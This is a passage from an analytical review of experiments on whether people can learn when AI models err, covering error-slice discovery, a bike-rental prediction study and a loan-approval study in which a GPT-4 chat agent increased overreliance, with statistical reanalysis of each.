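|---|---|---|
| No lesson, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% |
| LIME lesson | 47% | 44% |
| Selected cases, everyone | 60% | 51% |
| Selected cases, accurate rules | 61% | 47% |
| Selected cases, inaccurate rules | 63% | 55% |

People with accurate rules on their screens still handed the AI almost half of the questions it was certain to get wrong. The AI got about 53% of all the questions they handed over right (95% interval 47% to 60%), compared with 47% if questions were handed over at random. The people who best avoided the AI's errors had no lesson. They could see each answer and presumably rejected some that looked wrong, so they didn't need to predict when the AI would fail. On overall performance, which combines people's own answers with the AI's, the selected-case lesson and the no-lesson condition were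 about equal, at 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100.

Whether people hand a question to the AI doesn't depend only on whether they expect it to be wrong. Someone who knows that the AI is bad at plants may still hand over a plant question because they can't answer it and wouldn't do better by keeping it. Mozannar and colleagues interpret their results to mean that people often don't follow their own recommendations. They also report that participants with accurate rules scored about nine points higher overall than those with inaccurate ones, but the study didn't assign participants to these groups. Careful readers probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly, and the accurate group did score higher on the questions they kept (74 against 61).

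The paper's simulations gave much better results. In a separate image task, four teaching examples raised a simulated student's accuracy with the AI from 91.0% to 96.3%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but unlike the real participants, this simulated student learned each region perfectly and always followed the advice.

### How a group of errors can suggest the wrong rule

Researchers know a simulated AI's correct rules in advance, but for a real model somebody has to propose a rule and check it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this with a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They showed 12 groups of 20 photographs to each of 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning. All the photographs in a group contained the same object, such as a train or broccoli, and red borders marked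 the ones in which the model had failed to detect it. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph on which the model does badly. This is error identification, since the students never had to judge whether the model would be right on a particular new photograph.

Two-thirds of the groups came from the slice-discovery algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, which search a model's results for sets of similar inputs with many errors. The rest were random selections of the model's errors. The students didn't know which method had produced a group.

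The researchers counted a student's hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photographs of that object in general:

$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy}(\text{all photographs}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{matching photographs}) > 0.2$$

The students wrote 180 hypotheses, and the researchers checked the 136 for which they found at least 15 matching photographs. By this test, 35% of the hypotheses from random errors were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 73% from Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That result is encouraging for Domino, but the 136 hypotheses came from 15 people, with up to three about the same group of photographs, so they carry less information than 136 independent ones. The study also had no condition in which people guessed without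 seeing any group, so we can't say how many of the 35% were lucky guesses.

A group of photographs can convincingly suggest a false rule. Suppose a model misses the train in 270 of 1,000 photographs of trains. People are standing nearby in 400 of the photographs, and the model misses the train in 108 of those. The error rate is 27% with or without people. But an algorithm that looks for similar errors could easily pick out 20 of the 108 and display them together. A student who saw these 20 would wrongly conclude that people confuse the model, because every photograph on the screen fits that rule.

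Bayes' rule shows what the display leaves out:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{people}) = \frac{P(\text{people} \mid \text{miss}) \, P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{people})}$$

Showing errors in a group draws attention to $P(\text{people} \mid \text{miss})$, the share of missed trains that have people nearby, and grouping similar cases makes that share look larger than it is. To find the error rate for trains with people, the student also needs to know how common people are in all the train photographs, just as the loan officer needed figures for all self-employed applicants. Johnson and colleagues did show a random sample of 40 photographs of each object with the errors marked. In the invented example, about 16 of those would include people and about four of the 16 would be errors, too few to tell a normal error rate from a somewhat higher one.

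Consistent with this account, Johnson and colleagues found that students' hypotheses were not correct more often when they matched more of the 20 photographs, which suggests that a consistent pattern is not a sign of a real failure mode. Among the algorithms' groups, hypotheses that matched at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses. Students still found the algorithms' groups much easier to describe than random errors, so ease of description is a poor guide to whether a rule is true. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. In one of these, all three said that the model struggles with broccoli on pizza. For another 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

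### Checking a rule against new photographs

The result of checking a hypothesis depends on which new photographs the researchers find. For "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues ranked the available photographs using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They then looked through the 80 best matches and kept up to 40 that fitted the description.

CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views, which are easier for the detector. The detector found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli. The researchers tried three ways to allow for this. Their main check compared the photographs that matched the hypothesis with the 100 most typical photographs of the same object. The second compared them with all photographs of the object. The third did the same but changed the search to favour images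 that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone, which turned up harder cases.

| Share of hypotheses correct | Compared with typical photographs | Compared with all photographs | Compared with all, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The ranking is the same under both checks, so the evidence that Domino's groups are better than random errors is fairly solid. But the percentages are not reliable. About a third of the students' hypotheses were true under one check and about two-thirds under the other, even though anyone can see what the photographs in this task show.

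Even a correct hypothesis may not reliably predict whether the model will fail on a particular photograph. If the model detects 76% of aeroplanes overall and 50% of those in some group, the hypothesis passes the 20-point threshold, but someone who uses it to predict an error on every photograph in that group will be wrong half the time. Johnson and colleagues asked students to estimate the model's accuracy on the photographs they had described. These estimates would help to show whether the students understood this limitation, but none of the paper's main tests uses them.

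### What made the examples useful

Feedback is the best-supported of the possible ingredients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared people with and without feedback on the same task and found that it improved their prediction of the model's errors. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people got neither feedback nor examples of mistakes, and the chosen examples did not measurably improve their prediction of errors. The two tasks differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence, but it makes sense that people need to find out when a model was wrong to learn when it will be wrong in the future.

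The choice of errors also matters. Students in Johnson and colleagues' study came up with the fewest correct rules when they saw random errors. But a method that chooses cases well for one purpose may not suit another. Bayesian teaching selects examples that point to the answer on one photograph, while slice discovery finds errors that have something in common. Neither is designed to show how often the model succeeds on similar cases.

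Mozannar and colleagues also included questions the model answered correctly, contrasting questions on either side of a boundary. The design is sensible, and their learners wrote more accurate rules than those who had the LIME lesson. To find out whether the contrast caused this difference, researchers would have to run the same lesson with and without it.

When people write down a rule, researchers can test it on new data. It is less clear that writing the rule helps the person who wrote it, because people with correct rules often handed questions to an AI that was bound to fail. Lack of practice may partly explain this. Each of the nine teaching cases covered a different topic, so participants wrote a rule about plants, for example, but never practised applying it to another question about plants. By contrast, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave people 50 rounds on a single question. An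 experiment could give everyone the correct rule and vary only the number of practice rounds, to separate the difficulty of finding a rule from the difficulty of using it.

Some of the students who studied groups of errors asked for a way to retrieve more photographs while writing a hypothesis, so they could test it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should especially retrieve counterexamples, because most existing tools retrieve cases similar to those that inspired the hypothesis. TalkToModel can already do much of this for data in tables. A loan officer who suspects that the model performs poorly on self-employed applicants could ask for its accuracy on them and compare that with its accuracy on everyone else.

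## A bike-rental study that asked people where the model fails

In the studies where experimenters chose the examples, participants could not ask the software questions. Kruschel and colleagues had all their participants practise on a selection of good and bad predictions, with feedback, and let half of them also question a conversational assistant. Everyone then had to say, without the assistant, where the model goes wrong. They did better than chance, but the two groups scored about the same.

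### Building a model with known weak regions

The model predicts how many bikes people will rent in a given hour, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It uses the temperature, wind speed, humidity, season, time of day and type of day. It is an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$\hat{y} = c + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of feature $j$. The software plots each $f_j$ as the model computes it, so a user can read off how many bikes a given wind speed adds to or subtracts from the prediction.

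To create errors that people could find in a short online session, the researchers trained the model on only a random part of the data. The model's average error rose from about 80 bikes to about 130, and some plots became implausible, including one in which high winds raised the predicted demand.

The researchers then compared this weak model with one trained on all the data. For feature $j$ at value $v$, the gap between the two can be written as

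$$\Delta_j(v) = \left| f_j^{\text{weak}}(v) - f_j^{\text{full}}(v) \right|$$

When people are asked where the model makes a substantial error, the correct answer is the range of values with the largest gap. Mozannar and colleagues also knew the correct answers in advance, but only because they had simulated an AI that always failed on certain topics. The bike-rental study uses a real model, whose errors are larger in some ranges than in others.

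The method can miss errors that both models share, and the full model is still off by about 80 bikes on average. A weak region also doesn't guarantee a bad prediction. Suppose the weak model's contribution for high wind is 70 bikes too high, and its contribution for high humidity is 60 too low. On a windy, humid day the two errors nearly cancel, leaving the total only 10 bikes too high. Someone who had correctly identified both regions would wrongly expect a large error.

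### Practice with help, then a test without it

The 42 participants, recruited online, had at least a year of work experience and jobs that involved making decisions in marketing, operations or similar areas. The study took them 74 minutes on average, and they could earn a bonus of up to £8 for accurate predictions. In a tutorial, they learned to read the plots. They also learned that the model was imperfect and that inaccurate predictions had caused trouble for the bike service, so they knew to look for errors.

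In the learning phase, participants worked through 16 cases. For each one, they saw the model's prediction and the plots, entered their own estimate, and then got feedback on the prediction and their estimate. The model predicted eight cases well and eight badly, and the researchers had picked the bad ones from regions where it was weak. One group could question an assistant that was built on an OpenAI language model and could run functions on the prediction model. The other group could open a page of questions and answers based on common questions from a pretest and the topics the assistant was designed to cover.

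Participants then made predictions for new but comparable cases, without feedback or either form of help. The study measured prediction accuracy as the average distance between these predictions and the true number of rentals. Finally, participants answered eight five-option questions about how the model behaves (model understanding) and eight six-option questions about where it makes a substantial error (error identification).

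Kruschel and colleagues say they removed the feedback and the help for this phase, but they don't mention removing the plots. If the plots were still on screen during the final questions, a participant could have noticed the odd wind plot then, without having learned anything from the practice cases.

### Better than the model, but unsure where it fails

| | Assistant | Written guidance | For comparison | Advantage of the assistant, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
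|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error identification | 34% | 31% | 17% by chance | 0.19 (−0.42 to 0.79) |
| Model understanding | 50% | 47% | 20% by chance | 0.15 (−0.45 to 0.76) |
| Average error, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.46) |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming 21 people in each group, which fits the published averages. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and the group with written guidance scored slightly higher on prediction accuracy.

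Overall, the participants were off by 99.31 bikes on average, about 21 fewer than the model (95% interval roughly 15 to 27). But their knowledge of the model's weak regions was limited. They answered about 2.6 of the eight error questions correctly, compared with the 1.3 expected from guessing. If each person knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they knew about a fifth of the answers, or between one and two of the eight. By the same calculation, they knew about a third of the answers to the questions on model understanding.

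Even a fifth may be too high an estimate, because random guessing is probably too low a baseline. A model trained on too little data tends to go wrong where data is scarce, which is often at the extremes, such as very strong winds. A person who had never seen this model could pick the most extreme range every time and might well be right more than one time in six. A group that answered the questions without the learning phase would have shown how often such a rule gives the right answer.

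### How common sense can beat a weak model

The researchers chose bike rentals because most people have sensible intuitions about them, and they acknowledge that participants may have relied on those intuitions instead of learning about the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by the same five researchers, gives some idea of how well people predict rentals by intuition. In that experiment, 280 people predicted bike rentals with a model whose average error was about 80 bikes. In one condition, 92 people chose between accepting all of the model's predictions and making all 20 themselves without seeing the model's. Forty-seven chose the model and 45 worked alone, and the average error across all 92 was 128.3 bikes.

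The paper doesn't give a separate figure for the people who worked alone, but we can estimate it. If the model was off by its usual 80 bikes on those 20 cases, they must have been off by nearly 180. If the model was off by 100, they were off by about 160. These people had chosen not to use the model, so they may not be typical, and the cases were different from those in the later study. Still, it seems unlikely that people using intuition alone would have a lower error than even the weak model's 120.56.

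Intuition combined with the model's prediction is another matter. In the earlier experiment 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Averaging two imperfect estimates can beat both of them, because their errors partly cancel. If the model is typically off by $m$ and the person by $h$, and the errors are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, the best weighted average is off by

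$$\frac{mh}{\sqrt{m^2 + h^2}}$$

With $m = 120$ and $h = 170$, this comes to 98 bikes, almost exactly what the participants achieved. A person can get this result by moving every model prediction a third of the way towards their own guess, without knowing where the model is weak. In practice the gain would be smaller, since people and models tend to do worse in the same unusual hours, but feedback could have improved people's own guesses.

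Kruschel and colleagues report only the overall average, but separate results for the cases that the model predicted well and badly would help to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the model predicted half of the test cases badly, as in the learning phase. Participants could have achieved their average improvement of 21 bikes by improving the bad predictions by 42 and leaving the good ones alone, which would suggest that they knew which to correct. They could also have improved the bad predictions by 80 and made the good ones worse by 38, as someone who adjusts every prediction might.

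### What could have taught people the errors

Both groups got the same plots, feedback and warning, so comparing them can't show whether any of these helped.

Feedback is the most likely cause, given that Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a 13-point gain in error prediction when they varied it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support by re-analysing 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared the combined performance of person and AI with that of whichever did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though that interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

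The bike-rental study had both explanations and feedback, so its participants' success fits this pattern. But only ten of the 74 studies had a condition with feedback, and none of them randomly assigned whether people got it. Studies that give feedback may also differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

The evidence that the plots help is weaker. In the earlier experiment, people who saw plots of the model were off by 108.8 bikes on average, compared with 115.9 for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But that model was fairly accurate, so people had little to object to in its plots. Plots may be more useful when they show something absurd. If so, the result wouldn't apply to failures that look reasonable. A loan officer could study a plot for self-employment and see nothing odd in it, even if the model judged those applicants badly.

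The even mix of good and bad practice cases may also have left participants too suspicious of the model. Kruschel and colleagues raise this possibility and plan to use a more realistic share of errors. That will make the task harder, because if one case in ten were bad, a person would need about 80 practice cases to see eight failures.

### The smallest effect that 42 people could reveal

Kruschel and colleagues write that, because the observed effect was small, they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but the numbers don't support that. With 21 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.89 standard deviations. The assistant would have to raise error-identification scores from 31% to about 45%, or improve predictions by about 18 bikes, which is nearly as much as participants'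 whole advantage over the model.

The study could have missed a smaller benefit that could still matter. If the assistant really improved scores by half a standard deviation, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three, and would show an advantage no larger than the observed 0.19 about 15% of the time. The observed effect has a wide margin of error, so its small size is weak evidence that the true effect is small. The data do make a very large benefit, of about a full standard deviation, unlikely.

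If the true effect is the size observed, a large enough sample would make it statistically significant. For error identification, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would take roughly 900 people. Bohlen and colleagues had already done this kind of calculation for the plots in their own experiment, and found that a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.15 would take around 2,000 participants. A benefit that small might not justify building an assistant, but that doesn't mean a larger study would also find no significant effect.

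In the study by Mindlin and colleagues, a menu user had a 65% chance of outscoring a report reader, a difference of roughly 0.54 standard deviations. That value lies inside the interval for error identification in the bike-rental study, so the two results don't contradict each other. A study with 42 people would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

The result also depends on how much people used the assistant, and Kruschel and colleagues describe engagement as modest. If a third of the group used it seriously and gained half a standard deviation, and the others ignored it, the group's average gain would be about 0.17 standard deviations. The study therefore measures the effect of offering people an assistant, which may be much smaller than the effect of a long conversation with one.

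People may also not know what to ask, since someone who sees nothing wrong with the wind plot has no reason to raise it. *Explanation Navigator* reports a similar problem with how people read explanations. In interviews with nine people, an ordinary conversational explainer didn't reliably correct misreadings, because it answered the next question without telling people that they had misunderstood the last explanation. The researchers then built a version that points out what an explanation cannot show. In an online study with 316 people, this version made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that the explanation didn't support. Recognising such conclusions is different from finding a model's errors, but the result suggests that an assistant could do more by raising problems itself. An assistant for the bike model could point out that the model had very little data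 on windy days.

Kruschel and colleagues presented their work at the 2026 European Conference on Information Systems as a short paper with preliminary results. The full study they announced does not appear to have come out by early October 2026. They plan to vary the plots, the feedback and the type of help separately, to include a group with no help, and to add a model whose workings people can't see. That design would address most of the questions above if enough people take part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two types of help, they would need about 64 people with each type. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need nearly 400 with each type.

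### Explanations and performance in other studies

Earlier experiments give good reason to expect a small effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. People who received an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Their advantage over people who received the predictions alone was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), which means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one with only predictions about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictions.

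Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The advantage of explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

Explanation by example did no better than other kinds. Its advantage over predictions alone was 0.07, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The corresponding figures were 0.11 for feature attribution and −0.02 for counterfactual examples. The differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

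If adding explanations to an AI's advice changes performance by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, adding a conversation to those explanations might not change it by much more. The bike-rental results are compatible with an effect that small, but also with many other possibilities. A study would need close to 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations.

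Haag's averages are also a poor guide to this question, because the meta-analysis leaves out most of the relevant research. It covers only tasks where people choose between set options, so an experiment about the number of bikes would not qualify. It requires a comparison group without explanations, which Kruschel and colleagues didn't have. It also excludes studies in which people predict a model's output, and studies that show explanations only after a task to help people with the next one. Those last two exclusions make the remaining studies easier to compare, but they remove the experiments closest to testing whether people can apply what they learn from explanations to later cases.

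## A loan-approval study in which conversation increased overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow a model's advice. The study gave 306 people ten loan decisions each, with advice from a model that was right on seven of them. People with explanations of any kind were more likely to give up a correct decision when the model disagreed. This happened most in a group that could question an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.

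### Deciding before and after the advice

Participants, recruited online, saw eleven facts about an applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. Recording the first decision made it possible to tell whether a person who ended up agreeing with the model had followed it or had already reached the same conclusion. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an earlier paper co-written by He and Gadiraju, measures reliance only on cases where the person and the AI disagree at first.

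The five groups differed in what came with the recommendation:

- **No explanation** (61 people): the recommendation alone.
- **Dashboard** (61): tabs with five kinds of explanation.
- **Menu conversation** (62): the same explanations in a chat, where people chose questions by clicking buttons.
- **Steered conversation** (61): the same chat, adapted to the three features that the person had named as reasons for their first decision. Someone who had relied on income could go straight to how income affects the model's recommendations in general.
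- **GPT-4 agent** (61): a chat in which people could type any question. The agent ran the explanation methods and described the results in its own words.

The explanations were a ranking of the most important features, a plot of one feature's general effect, a counterfactual example, a what-if editor and the steps of a decision tree. Participants had to view at least two kinds for each applicant. Only the counterfactuals and what-if edits are explanations by example. He et al. do not describe giving participants a list of the model's mistakes or feedback on the true answers, so participants had to use what they already knew about lending to spot a bad recommendation.

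### Two measures of reliance

Suppose the loan officer takes part and makes these decisions:

| Invented example | Agreed at first | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed, then kept her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (7 applicants) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model wrong (3 applicants) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a correct recommendation is wrong. She was initially wrong about three applicants the model got right and switched on two of them, so her rate of correct switching is 2/3. She was initially right about two applicants the model got wrong and kept her decision on one, so her resistance to wrong advice is 1/2. The applicant whom both she and the model misjudged doesn't count towards either measure.

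$$\text{correct switching} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{correct decisions kept}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

The first measure is called relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the second relative self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits both to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

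Like other measures of reliance, neither shows whether people can predict the model's errors, since high resistance may only reflect confidence in their own judgement.

### More switching, in both directions

| Group | Correct switching | Resistance to wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 |
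| Menu conversation | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Steered conversation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 |

All four groups that received explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less than the group that received none. Only the menu conversation significantly improved correct switching. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

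The dashboard accounts for much of the drop in resistance, so conversation is not the only cause. The menu conversation scored 0.06 lower than the dashboard, but the 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, includes zero (0.21 lower to 0.09 higher). The GPT-4 agent scored 0.18 lower than the dashboard, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.31 lower. The evidence that conversation causes more overreliance than a dashboard therefore comes from the GPT-4 group.

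The published figures also allow a simpler check. Each final decision either accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a correct decision either accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If a group agrees with the model on a share $G$ of the ten cases and is correct on a share $A$, the average number of wrong recommendations it accepts, out of three, is

$$W = \frac{10G - 10A + 3}{2}$$

| Calculated | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when the model was wrong |
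|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Menu conversation | 90% | 87% |
| Steered conversation | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 agent | 87% | 93% |

These figures include cases where the person agreed with the model from the start. In every group, people accepted wrong recommendations about as often as right ones. Explanations made them accept more of both, much as heat maps made people doubt both right and wrong answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

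Accuracy hardly changed because the GPT-4 group accepted about 0.8 more right recommendations per person than the group without explanations, but also about 0.7 more wrong ones. If only half of the recommendations had been right, and people had accepted right and wrong ones at the rates seen in the study, accuracy would have been about 53% without explanations and 47% with the GPT-4 agent.

All five groups also scored below the 70% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got around 60% right. Following the model was therefore sensible for someone who couldn't tell when it was wrong, so low resistance alone doesn't show that participants were careless.

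### Three wrong recommendations

Every participant saw the same ten applicants, and the model was wrong about three of them. It rejected two who were creditworthy and approved one who was not, and it was highly confident in two of these three mistakes. All the evidence about wrong advice therefore comes from three cases. Recruiting more participants would make the averages for these cases more precise, but it wouldn't show how people respond to other mistakes. If the explanations for one of the three were unusually convincing, that alone could change a group's score considerably.

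Each person's score is based on even fewer cases, because a wrong recommendation counts towards resistance only if the person was right at first. By a rough calculation, that leaves one or two cases per person. Most individual scores must have been 0 or 1, because the spread of scores in each group is close to the maximum possible for that group's average.

Some people probably had no such case, and for them the formula divides zero by zero. He and colleagues do not say how they scored them. The published averages imply that people who saw no explanations switched to right advice 35% of the time and to wrong advice 43% of the time, yet their overall switching rate is 31%, when it would normally fall between those two figures. Scoring undefined cases as zero could produce this pattern, because someone who never had a chance to resist wrong advice would count as having followed it every time.

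*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis by Aishwarya (2023), found that people in both menu-based conversation groups agreed with the model more often than those without explanations, even before they saw its advice on a case. People who already agree with the model have no chance to resist its advice, so this higher initial agreement could make conversation look worse than it is.

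But the scoring rule can't easily explain the whole result for GPT-4. By the calculation above, the group without explanations made the right final decision in about 55 of its 183 encounters with wrong advice, and the GPT-4 group in about 12. If GPT-4 users had kept their correct decisions 57% of the time, they would have made the right initial decision in only about 21 of the 183, which seems too few. The researchers released their data and code in February 2025 as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*, so others can recalculate the scores.

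The thesis reports the same reliance figures for the first four groups, which had 245 people, so it is an earlier report of the same experiment and not a replication. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan (the design and hypotheses they had recorded before collecting data). People in that group may therefore have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

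### What the study found about understanding

Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two menu-based conversations. This result does not support the abstract's claim that conversation can give people a better understanding of the AI system than a dashboard does. The averages in Aishwarya's thesis don't consistently favor either format. On a scale from 1 to 5, menu users gave a slightly higher rating than dashboard users for how well the explanations helped them understand the influential features (4.24 against 4.09), but a slightly lower one for understanding why the system gave particular explanations (3.95 against 4.13).

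The claim about trust has a similar problem. The paper reports "partial support" for higher trust because people who had conversations scored marginally higher on one of three trust scales. No difference from the dashboard was significant, and the thesis, which used the same four groups, concluded that the hypothesis was not supported. Later readers may still rely on the abstract. Kruschel and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that conversation improves tested understanding and trust.

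The study's only measure of tested understanding compared the three features a participant named with the model's own ranking. If the most important of the eleven features is worth 11 points and the least important is worth 1, and the named features are worth $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the standard form of this score is

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{r_1 + r_2/\log_2 3 + r_3/2}{11 + 10/\log_2 3 + 9/2}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and three features picked at random would average about 0.59. According to the thesis, people without explanations averaged 0.79, and those with the dashboard or either menu-based conversation averaged 0.88. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations.

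This is surprising, because GPT-4 users asked for the ranking of important features significantly more often than people in the menu-based conversations. Perhaps the ranking was harder to pick out of the agent's longer answers. The score is also an odd measure of understanding, because participants named the features behind their own decisions. Someone who knew which features the model used, but thought they were the wrong ones, would get a low score. The score therefore measures agreement with the model's choice of features as much as knowledge of it, and is much less direct than asking people where the model fails, as the bike-rental study did.

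### An illusion of understanding, or something else

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, which led people to trust the model when they shouldn't have. A fluent GPT-4 agent would make people feel they understood more without improving their understanding.

The correlations partly fit this account. People who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the features resisted wrong advice less (a correlation of −0.29). But the correlation between resistance and the feature-matching score was almost the same, at −0.30. If a false sense of understanding were the cause, people whose reasons matched the model's should have resisted its mistakes better. The researchers also didn't measure the illusion itself or any gap between what people thought they knew and what they could show. They left the GPT-4 group, where the illusion should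 have been strongest, out of their test of self-rated understanding. That group also reported slightly less trust than the other groups given explanations, but the difference was not significant.

Fluent text may persuade people without making them feel they understand. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to believe long written explanations that seemed plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic. Feustel and colleagues similarly found that laypeople preferred a language model's wording even where experts judged it less accurate.

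The GPT-4 agent may also have served as a second adviser. Its users sent 1,946 messages, some of which asked for its opinion, for example on whether the application was creditworthy. The paper doesn't report how the agent replied. If it supported the model's recommendation, users could reasonably have thought that two sources agreed, even though the agent was working from the model's output.

Tiredness is another possible explanation. The five groups' average times ranged from 22 to 62 minutes, and the longer a group took on average, the less resistance it showed. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid £4, plus 5p for each correct decision. For the average GPT-4 user, the basic payment came to less than £4 an hour. People who had already spent longer than expected might well have accepted the recommendations in order to finish. With only five groups, this pattern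 is weak evidence, but the researchers could test the idea by comparing early and late cases, since each person saw the applicants in a random order.

Neither persuasion nor tiredness fully explains the result. If people were generally more willing to accept advice, they should also have switched more often when the advice was right, but the GPT-4 group did so no more often than the dashboard group (0.48 against 0.50). Either the agent was especially convincing about the three mistakes, or the small number of cases and the scoring distort the comparison.

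Researchers could separate these causes by keeping the free-form chat and changing only whether a template or a model words the answers. Barbu and colleagues built a system in which people type their own questions but fixed templates display the results. Comparing such a system with a GPT-4 agent that wrote its own answers, under equal time limits, would show how much the wording matters.

### Steering people to their own reasons

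The steered conversation was meant to make people more critical by comparing their reasons with the model's. It did not significantly change trust or either measure of reliance relative to the ordinary menu conversation. Correct switching was slightly lower (0.52 against 0.60), and resistance was almost the same (0.26 against 0.23).

The steering may have directed participants to the wrong question. A participant who relied on income learned how the model uses income, but not whether that use is correct. Learning that the model gives income little weight could just as easily make participants doubt their own judgment as doubt the model.

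The experiment also tested only part of the idea behind its design. He and colleagues drew on evaluative AI, a 2023 proposal by Tim Miller in which software gives evidence for and against each option. Aishwarya's thesis notes that evaluative AI does this without recommending one. The experiment kept the recommendation on the screen, so people could weigh their own reasons and then follow the model anyway. Removing the recommendation would avoid that problem but leave people with no advice to accept or resist.

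### Other experiments and possible remedies

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) adds no independent evidence for this result unless the researchers can explain why its figures match the loan study's. It reports that 57 people judged alerts about attacks on drones with no explanation, a dashboard or a conversation, and that the conversation group again resisted wrong advice least. But except for two accuracy averages, the figures in its results table match the loan study's for the corresponding groups to two decimal places, including averages, spreads and test statistics. Two separate experiments with different people and tasks would not produce such a match. The statistics also don't fit the smaller sample. With 57 people, the reported averages and spreads for resistance would give a test statistic of around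 10, but the table has 38.26.

Experiments without a conversation give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples improved correct switching by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature attribution alone, but lowered resistance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The loan study found the same trade-off, which suggests that examples can make advice more convincing without showing people when to reject it. But *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an earlier study in which explanations affected correct switching and had no significant effect on resistance.

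A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also found little harm from written explanations. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without natural-language explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The 95% interval for the odds of overriding with explanations runs from 31% lower to 20% higher. In the loan study, by contrast, the odds of resisting were about 70% lower with the GPT-4 agent than with the dashboard. If both results hold, the agent must have done something that written explanations don't always do, such as answering follow-up questions or giving opinions.

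One suggested remedy is to show people evidence that doesn't come from the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more often also reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence in the first place. *Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supportive explanations only when a person's trust is low, on the theory that people who already trust the system are more likely to accept them without checking.

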